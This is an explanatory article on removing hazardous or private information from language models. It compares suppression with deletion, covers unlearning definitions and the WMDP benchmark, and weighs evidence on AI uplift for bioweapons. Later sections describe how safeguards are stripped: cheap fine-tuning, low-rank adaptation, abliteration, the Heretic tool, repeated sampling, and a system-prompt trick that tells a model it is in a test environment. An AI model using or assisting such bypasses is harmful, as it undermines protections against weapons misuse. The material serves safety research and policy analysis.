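# Removing Sensitive Information from AI Models: When Deletion Is Needed and When Suppression Is Enough

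## What does it mean to remove information from a model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, a set of numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets. The weights also store what the model has learned, which may include information its developer doesn't want it to have, such as a private person's date of birth or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. The developer then has two broad options: suppression, which keeps the information out of the model's output but leaves it in the weights, and removal, which leaves none of it in the weights.

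Developers can filter the training data so that the model never learns the information, which is called prevention, or change a trained model so that its weights no longer contain it, which is called deletion. The most confusing term is "unlearning", which covers any method meant to make a trained model forget, whether the result is deletion or only suppression. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns that people who treat the two results as interchangeable expect things of unlearning that it cannot deliver.

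### How a fact gets into the weights

A model learns a harmless fact, such as the founding of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948, during pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it processes an enormous body of text. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. When a sentence about the WHO's founding reaches "1948", the adjustment makes the model slightly more likely to predict 1948 after similar words. One adjustment has little effect, but many pages mention the date, and after enough of them the model completes the sentence correctly.

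Each shift is spread over many weights, which also hold the effects of many other shifts. Even a fairly small model trains on a lot of text. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. A training dataset works like a database, as Bogen and colleagues point out, and a developer can find a document there and delete it. The trained model has no entry for the WHO that someone could look up and blank out. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) likens data a model has trained on to a cheesecake that someone has already eaten.

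Researchers try to find where a model stores particular knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that look for the neurons most strongly tied to a topic, and methods that edit or prune particular weights. But facts are entangled, so the side effects of removing one are hard to predict. For example, a model that has learned that the WHO had its fiftieth anniversary in 1998 also holds the founding year, 1948, in another form. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) asks whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also forget that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The developer has to decide which related facts to remove, because the weights don't determine this.

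Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a much smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and to make the assistant refuse dangerous requests. It changes the weights by the same procedure as pretraining, but the change seems fairly shallow. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around unchanged capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can restore a capability that seemed lost. A model trained to refuse a question may therefore well still contain the information needed to answer it.

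### What stays in the weights

Suppose a developer wants to remove the WHO's founding year, 1948, from a model. The easiest method is a filter that blocks any answer containing the year, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer could instead change the weights somewhat by fine-tuning the model to reply "I don't know", training it to answer "1949", or scrambling its internal signals whenever the WHO comes up so that it produces nonsense. Researchers have published techniques of all these kinds as "unlearning", but Yoon and colleagues review them and find that none guarantees a model like one that never had the data. The link between the WHO and 1948 can survive any of them, and someone who finds the right prompt or can fine-tune the model may get the date out again, which is called recovery.

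After a true deletion, the model no longer contains the date, so no one can extract it. The model could still learn to output 1948, but only if someone taught it the date again, which is relearning. The same is true after prevention, where the developer removes every passage that gives the date from the training text before training begins. In both cases, the model keeps the rest of its knowledge, including anything that would help it guess the date.

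Deletion is the hard one to achieve. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026)

 still lists it as an open challenge, and places most gradient-based methods on its lowest rung, behavioral suppression. A method's purpose does not settle the matter either. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by whether their inventors intended removal or suppression, and then review evidence that many methods meant for removal behave like suppression. Telling the two apart takes a definition of deletion, and researchers work with two.

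### Matching a model that never saw the data

The older definition comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. A search engine can comply by dropping links from its index. A company that has trained a model on the data has no equivalent step, and Bogen and colleagues think that requiring it to scrap a model also trained on thousands of other people's data would probably be an extreme reading of the article. In 2015 the computer scientists Cao and Yang coined the term unlearning for an alternative, which was to build systems that could forget particular data completely and quickly. The natural standard for comparison was the model the company would have had if it had never trained on the data.

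Formally, let D be the training data, F the forget set (the data that the model should lose) and R the retain set, here everything in D outside F. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights, and the comparison has to be between distributions. Unlearning is exact when the unlearned models have the same distribution over weights as models trained from scratch on R alone. It is approximate when the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance. A common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one record can affect a result. For every set S of possible weights,

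Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. With ε and δ both at zero, the match is exact.

Retraining from scratch meets this standard automatically, but it is expensive. An early technique called SISA reduces the expense by splitting the data into shards and training a separate model on each, so the company has to retrain only one model after a deletion request. But *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. Checking an approximation also takes a lot of computation. Liu describes a 2023 competition in which each entry had to produce 512 unlearned versions of a small image model, for comparison with 512 retrained ones. On the organizers' measure, the retrained models scored about 0.19 and the winning entry about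 0.12. This test is impractical for large language models because it would require retraining hundreds of them.

A more serious limitation, stressed by Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, is that the standard removes only the additional knowledge the model gained from the forget set. Suppose the company deletes one encyclopedia article about the WHO. A model retrained without the article still completes the sentence with 1948, because it learned the date from other pages, so an unlearned model that does the same passes. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling this "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behavior, measured against a model trained without any example of it. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for the narrow sense. The narrow standard may satisfy a person who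 wants a company to stop using her data, but it does little for someone worried about weapons.

The wider standard is hard to meet because somebody must find every example. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah et al., 2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing a song or a book, whose text may appear in quotations and near-duplicates across a trillion-token corpus. Forget sets built by searching for the text in natural ways often led to weak suppression. Even a complete forget set may not be enough, since models generalize. For example, Bogen and colleagues note that an image model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him.

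### No trace of the answer

The move from privacy to safety made these gaps matter more. In recent years researchers have tried to make models unlearn toxic language, the Harry Potter books and knowledge useful for weapons. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable application, because it concerns specific, identifiable data points, whereas a model can rebuild a dangerous capability from benign knowledge it keeps. Safety depends much more on whether a fact is still in the model than on which document it came from.

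Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned that question into a definition. If the answer to a question had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Their example is whether the WHO's founding year is 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Both sets of weights are random variables, because training involves chance and because the training text depends on Y. The unlearning process U has fully removed the information if and only if

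I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

We can imagine two histories that are identical except that the WHO was founded in 1948 in one and 1949 in the other, and all books and web pages give the matching year. A developer trains a model in each history and applies the same unlearning method. An examiner with unlimited computing power then receives one of the two models, chosen with equal probability, and tries to determine which history it came from. The examiner starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the weights always reveal the history, the mutual information between the weights and the founding year is one bit. If they let the examiner judge correctly 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, it is about half a bit. If the examiner can do no better than chance, it is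 zero, and the information has been removed.

An output filter fails this test because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Refusal training fails whenever the examiner can still recover the date from the model. A model that has learned to give the wrong year also fails. It answers 1949 in the first history and 1948 in the second, so the examiner can find the right year by reversing the answer, and the mutual information is still a full bit. An evaluation that only counted correct answers would give this model a score of zero, wrongly suggesting that the date had been removed.

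The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge narrows down most answers. For example, anyone with a rough idea of what the WHO is can rule out that it began a million years ago, but general knowledge doesn't help them choose between 1948 and 1949. A stranger's birthday and many arbitrary technical details are similarly hard to guess. If a model's other knowledge points to an answer, its weights carry information about that answer however well the unlearning worked, and removing all of that information would mean destroying the other knowledge too. The definition doesn't cover skills such as programming, and Deeb and Roger say that their evaluation does not extend to unlearning such capabilities. Weapons knowledge mixes arbitrary details with things that a competent chemist could reason out, so the definition covers only part of it.

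A model can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. A model retrained without one encyclopedia article meets the retraining standard exactly but still holds the full bit about 1948. A model that an unlearning method has wrecked might carry no information about the date and yet look nothing like a retrained one. Retraining satisfies both standards when the forget set contains every passage that bears on an unguessable fact, because the weights then have no way to depend on the answer.

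We can't rerun history with a different founding year to measure directly how much information remains, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining the unlearned model on some of the facts and testing whether others return. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model may relearn the facts quickly even if no information about them remains.

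### Forget sets, retain sets and a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

In practice most unlearning methods fine-tune the model toward two goals at once. They minimize a combined loss,

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain,

where the first term rewards worse performance on the forget set, the second rewards unchanged performance on the retain set, and λ sets the balance. The simplest forget term runs ordinary training in reverse, making the forget set's text less probable. Without the retain term this can ruin the model for everything else. The retain set here is usually just a sample of what the model should keep, since the whole of the remaining training data would be far too large.

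A public forget set containing the most dangerous facts about weapons would itself be dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses proxies. The first version of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote questions about material that precedes, is closely related to, or is a component of hazardous knowledge, and removed whatever they judged sensitive. Two models had similar accuracy on the public questions and on the 122 sensitive biology questions that were withheld, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the proxy measures hazardous knowledge reasonably well.

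Li and colleagues also released material for unlearning. Their forget set for biology consists of research papers, and their retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had prepared retain sets closer to the subject, but their method worked better when the two sets differed clearly, because training on similar text tended to restore what the model had just lost. Using an early form of the method now known as RMU, which disrupts the model's internal signals on hazardous text, they lowered one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its accuracy on the exam's virology and computer security questions fell sharply.

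WMDP scores can be misleading as evidence of removal. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so a model could lack the knowledge and still appear to have kept much of it. They had three other language models answer from the options alone, discarded the questions those models could guess, and kept a more robust subset of 868. Scores far below chance (25%) don't show that the knowledge is gone either. As with the model that always answers 1949, consistently avoiding the right option requires information about which one it is.

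Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP before they could use it, because some questions draw on the same piece of information and others test skills, so training on one question can help a model answer another. The benchmark also tests knowledge of facts rather than the ability to use them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high-scoring model may lack the reasoning to combine the steps toward a weapon. Most importantly for distinguishing deletion from suppression, WMDP does not compare models with a retrained one. It records whether a model answers correctly, so Yoon and colleagues class it as a measure of capability suppression. WMDP is still in use, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a new unlearning method on it, again with WMDP's papers as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set.

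## What harm could removal prevent?

Unlearning papers usually report a test score, such as a model's accuracy on WMDP, but the safety case for removal depends on what someone could have done with the removed information. For a model to contribute to an attack, someone must intend harm, have access to the model and get hazardous information out of it. The information must also give them uplift, meaning a better chance of success than their other means would. They must then obtain materials and carry out the attack.

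Removal takes the information out of the model and so reduces the uplift. It has no effect on what people intend, which models they can use or what they can buy. (With personal data the chain is much shorter, since disclosure can itself be the harm.)

### From intent to attack

According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), several people who work on biological risks worry that AI tools could make it easier for groups like Aum Shinrikyo to attack. The cult released sarin nerve gas on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. But successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that this is because most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do seldom have the necessary biological training and resources.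 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that a powerful model could give malicious but otherwise average people the expertise they lack, and removal is a response to that fear.

It is hard to tell whether a user intends harm. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had banned working scientists whose use of its Claude models could have supported the development of biological weapons. It described five cases but could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, and it noted that the same information could also lead to a vaccine. A company that blocks suspicious users has to judge their intent every time. Removing the information from the model avoids that judgment, but it also withholds the information from vaccine researchers.

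The last part of the chain may well be the hardest. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organization RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of bioweapons programs, argues that easy access to the technology misleads people into thinking the weapons are easy to make. She thinks the main barrier is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* says that public debate treats the threat as nearer than practitioners do, and attributes this to advocacy groups' focus on worst cases.

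### Measuring uplift

We can write uplift as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model).

"Without the model" means using the attacker's best alternatives, including the web, textbooks and other models. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose an attacker must make a workable plan, then succeed at the laboratory work, and finally obtain materials and carry out a release. Each percentage is the chance of completing a stage for someone who has completed the earlier stages, so the chance of the whole attack is the product of the three.

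| Invented example | Plan | Laboratory work | Materials and release | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| With the model | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1.0% |
| With the model after removal | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.2% |

The original model gives an uplift of 0.9 percentage points. Removal reduces this to 0.1 points, because the model can still help a little with planning. Removal therefore prevents 0.8 points of uplift. If a thousand people tried, we would expect about ten successful attacks with the original model and two with the changed one.

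Researchers often report uplift as a ratio instead, which can be misleading. Suppose the laboratory work were much harder, with a 1% chance of success whether or not the attacker had the model. The model would then raise the chance of a successful attack from 0.01% to 0.05%, which is a fivefold increase but an uplift of only 0.04 percentage points. This difference could still matter if the attack might start a pandemic, so the calculation should also include the likely number of victims.

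The harm that removal prevents depends just as much on what attackers can get elsewhere. If they can download another model that offers the same help, removing the information from this one prevents almost no harm.

### Novices at a computer

Models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do. But a model's score doesn't measure how much a person would gain from using it.

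*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on difficult questions and computer exercises from eight test sets. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat the experts, who had worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

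The multiplier makes the change sound larger than it was. According to a blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them, so the assisted novices still got most answers wrong. They also often did worse than the models alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22% and assisted novices 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% unaided, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices were evidently not getting all the help the models could give, so uplift could grow as users become more skilled, even if the models stay the same.

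### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use language models as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off.

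Participants were told what they had to achieve but not how. They worked without guidance, chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The primary endpoint, the main result the researchers had committed in advance to measuring, was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

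Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

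The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that completing the whole sequence requires success at each task, and that with so few people finishing, one or two lucky participants can change the result considerably.

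The results on individual tasks were somewhat more favorable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, though the trial can't rule out none.

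Hong and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. Participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. They were also novices, so the trial doesn't show what a trained biologist would gain. Most importantly, the participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

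A later analysis of the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), gives a specific reason to expect newer models to help more. In the DNA assembly task, 60 participants with access to models requested materials, and the trial recorded 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several items, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

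This changes the likely explanation for the failures. If 56 people had started with the right materials, 12 successes would mean that only 21% managed the hands-on work. Because 29 did, the figure is 41%. That may overstate how easy the work was, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, wrong advice on a problem that a computer can solve held many participants back, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They also found that the older models performed much worse on badly written questions, which novices are especially likely to ask.

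### What developers and institutes conclude about newer models

The newest developer trial is much smaller. Reflection, which is preparing to release a model called Beam, tested whether an early version helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did. Twenty people took part, and none did any laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that an outlier affected it, yet concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. A trial of twenty people is too small to support that conclusion. Comparing the two models helps in deciding whether a release would add to what attackers already have, but it can't show that neither model helps, since two models can perform equally because both help a great deal. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory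 trials for more capable models.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a far larger trial, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The trial randomly assigned 527 red teams, groups that act as attackers, to three conditions, and experts assessed the results without knowing each team's condition. Uplift stayed below the study's threshold overall but slightly exceeded it for radiological weapons. Biological weapons raised the least concern. This is probably the most reassuring of the recent findings, although uplift below the threshold can still be above zero.

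Anthropic considers older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 too weak to have meaningfully helped a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but it no longer thinks this of its newer ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The misuse cases it published in September 2026 offer only limited support for its concern about the newer models. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers had kept the researcher away from its more capable models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design, as Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports. The case therefore doesn't show how much the stronger models would have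 helped.

Government institutes have mostly assessed what models can produce. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that by October 2026, developers, in their model reports, and the risk teams at the British and American AI institutes were treating a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. This is a judgment about risk, because nobody has measured how much AI helps an attacker across a whole attack. Guerra at RAND calls the end-to-end risk "really hard to test".

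Physical work still seems to limit what models can do for people. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that AI helps researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere (covered in Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, September 2026). *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of how well models handle laboratory procedures, found that they are comparatively good at reasoning from experimental evidence but worse on tasks that need tacit knowledge or an expert's intuition. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical execution, and that the benefit may also depend on the user's expertise. Nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models, so we don't know how much this gap has narrowed.

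### "It's already on the web"

Critics of the safety case object that models learned their biology from public documents, which an attacker could read directly. The formula's P(success without the model) already includes the chance of succeeding with information from the web. If the attacker would have found the same information there, removing it from the model prevents no harm.

The usual reply is that finding and using information takes expertise, which a model can partly replace. A novice who searches the web has to know which terms to enter, which of several conflicting protocols to trust and what the protocol leaves out. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesized answer and trying, probably unsuccessfully, to find the pieces oneself. A model can also explain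 a step in simpler words. Unlike a published protocol, it can suggest why an experiment failed when given a description of what happened.

Both main experiments bear on this dispute because their comparison groups had the internet. Zhang and colleagues found that novices working at a computer did much better with models than with the web alone, which is hard to reconcile with the objection. The laboratory results fit the objection better. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on the main endpoint, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model. A video can show how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile, which is hard to convey in text. A model's ability to select and explain information also helps only if the information is right, and Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly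 produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

To settle the matter for removal, researchers would need a trial with three groups: one with the internet alone, one with the internet and a current model without safeguards, and one with the internet and the same model after removal. If the first two groups did equally well, the objection would be right for that task. If only the unmodified model helped, the uplift would have come from the hazardous information, and removal would have worked. If both models helped equally, the uplift would have come from something that removal left in place. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included a group with a changed model.

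Such a trial would have to be large. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, as in the laboratory trial, it would need a little over 300 people per group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. With easier tasks, the trial would need fewer people but would resemble a real attack less. Including people with some laboratory training would also help, because they can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question.

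### Facts, know-how and skill

The share of the uplift that removal could prevent depends on what kind of knowledge produces the uplift. Some of this knowledge consists of facts, such as the temperature at which a particular reaction works. Like the WHO's founding year, such a fact may be practically impossible to work out from anything else the model has learned.

Only some practical know-how is written down, such as advice on what to check when cells stop growing. A model can learn and lose such advice much as it would a fact, though the same advice appears in many harmless protocols. The rest is manual skill and trained observation, and a text model can supply so little of this that there is not much to remove.

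General skills, such as programming, reasoning and analyzing data, don't depend on any particular passage. Barez and colleagues argue that such capabilities emerge from many pieces of knowledge working together and are spread more widely through the model's weights. A model can also know the relevant facts and still lack the skill to use them, as *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) illustrates. *LabBench* gave models the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 40% of the grading criteria. The models interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had knowledge they were failing to apply. This was a company's own small benchmark, with one attempt per task.

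Cybersecurity relies heavily on general skill. Someone who can read a program and understand how it handles unexpected input has much of the skill needed to find a weakness in it, and programmers need the same skill to fix the weakness. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could rebuild known attacks from basic programming concepts even after a developer removed every description of them. The model can also test its guesses on a computer within seconds and learn from the errors, whereas a missing biological detail may take weeks of laboratory work to rediscover, and each attempt uses up materials. Cyberattacks also need no pathogen or chemical precursor, so uplift leads more directly to harm. Removal would therefore be especially valuable in cybersecurity, but it is also least likely to work there unless it also makes the model a worse programmer.

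Biology and chemistry suit removal better because more of the hazard lies in specific details that a model can't easily deduce. But Barez and colleagues point out that a model might rebuild a lost synthesis route from ordinary chemistry. Some biology is also done entirely on a computer. The models in the laboratory trial gave bad advice partly because they analyzed DNA sequences poorly, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have since outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments. Removing facts about dangerous viruses would do little to reverse that improvement, because sequence analysis is a general skill that also applies to harmless DNA.

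## Who can recover information, and what does their access let them do?

How easily an attacker can recover suppressed information depends largely on their access to the model. A chatbot user can only type messages, whereas someone who has downloaded the model can change any of its weights. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, separates closed models, which people can use only through the developer's interface, from open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on. But the company that runs a closed model (the provider) may offer several kinds of access, and the model's weights can also leak.

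### Access through the provider

In a chat window, the user controls only their own messages and sees only the model's replies. The provider controls everything else and can add hidden instructions to each conversation, run classifiers on the messages and replies, and keep records tied to an account. An attacker with only this access has to find wording that gets the model to comply. *Guardrails Under Test* reports an experiment in which the organization Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism. The models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was to cause harm and 42% when it was to do research, although the technical content was the same. Most of the models were open-weight, so these percentages don't describe closed chatbots in particular.

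An API lets a customer's own program send requests to the model. The customer usually writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the AI security testing company Mindgard broke through the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with these instructions and telling the model that it was running in a secure test environment. The model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons, though the recipes may not work. The process took a week, and Mindgard didn't have to change the weights.

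API customers can also control sampling, the step in which a program picks each next token according to the model's probabilities. Because this step involves chance, a model that refuses a question once may answer it the next time. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of getting at least one answer in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

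This would be tedious by hand, but a program can send the requests in minutes. Some APIs also report the probabilities of the most likely tokens. If a developer has trained a model to reply "I don't know" when asked what year the WHO was founded, the model may still give 1948 a higher probability than 1949. A customer who can see those probabilities may learn the year even though the model never writes it.

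All of this passes through the provider's computers. The provider can notice that one account has sent the same question a hundred times, block the account, add a classifier or stop reporting probabilities. Such changes can take effect quickly. *BioTIER* (2026), which measures whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, tested four models twice, weeks apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by 28 percentage points, GPT-5.5's fell by 15, Grok 4.20's fell by 12, and Claude Opus 4.8's held steady. The shifts coincided with changes in the safeguards, so a provider can evidently correct or introduce a weakness within weeks, and an outside test of its safeguards may soon be out of date.

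A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights without receiving them. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a separate copy of the model on them and runs it for that customer. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that fine-tuning one commercial model this way on ten adversarial examples, for a few dollars, was enough to remove its safety behavior. Refusal training therefore offers little protection against a customer who can fine-tune freely. The provider can still inspect the examples, test the new copy before running it, keep its filters in place and delete the copy if something goes wrong.

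### Access to the weights

Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers without the provider, examine its internal signals at every step, and change whatever they like. Stolen weights and openly released weights give the same technical control. They differ mainly in how many people have a copy and whether the developer knows they do.

| Access | What the user can see | What the user can change | What the provider can observe | Whether a mistake can be corrected |
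|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The model's replies | Their own messages | Messages and replies, tied to an account | Yes, for future use |
| API | Replies, and sometimes token probabilities | Also the system prompt, the sampling and the number of attempts | All requests and replies | Yes, for future use |
| Fine-tuning service | Usually the same as with an API | Also the weights of a separate copy, through training examples | Also the training examples | Yes, for future use, and the provider can delete the copy |
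| Stolen or leaked weights | All weights and internal signals | All weights and any software around them | Possibly the theft, but not the use | Only if the developer recovers every copy |
| Openly released weights | All weights and internal signals | All weights and any software around them | Roughly how many downloads there are, but not the use | No, because existing copies keep working |

Even a chatbot's provider can correct only what happens next, and can't take back a dangerous detail or a private person's address that the model has already given someone.

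### Why filters and refusals fail

Someone who runs a model themselves can leave out its external filters, because the model works without them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think such filters are still worth releasing with open-weight models because they help users who want them, but describe disabling the filters as trivial for anyone with access to the model.

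Refusals are part of the model's learned behavior, so the attacker has to change the weights to remove them, for example by fine-tuning. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which someone reduced the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion weights to about 1%, using one graphics card and less than $200. They used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of additional weights.

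Another way is "abliteration", which edits the weights directly to disable the model's ability to refuse and needs no training data. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that this editing can make models perform measurably worse and that results at the largest scale are uncertain. Even so, researchers have demonstrated targeted removal of refusals on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

Both techniques depend on the hazardous information still being in the weights. If the developer had deleted it, abliteration would remove the model's refusals, but the model still could not produce the information, and the attacker would have to turn to relearning.

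Steph Guerra and her team at RAND likewise found that tampering with the safeguards of several open-weight models was "pretty trivial and low-cost". The models they evaluated had capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. Guerra says that "many capable actors" could obtain a highly capable open-weight model and remove its refusals. She adds that closed models can be tampered with too, and doubts that developers will ever achieve fully tamper-resistant safeguards.

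Losing the ability to monitor a model matters as much as losing its refusals. Anthropic could detect the suspected weapons research on Claude and use what it learned to strengthen its safeguards partly because its models run on a system it oversees, as CBS News notes. If the same scientists had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no conversations to examine and no accounts to ban. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a blog post on biosecurity, allows for some exceptions, such as open models rented from a cloud company, which may keep its own records.

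### Stripped models in 2026

Removing refusals used to require an expert, but free software now automates it. The Financial Times used a tool called Heretic to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin, a plant toxin. That answer isn't evidence that the model would be much help to a poisoner, since toxicology reference works list lethal doses.

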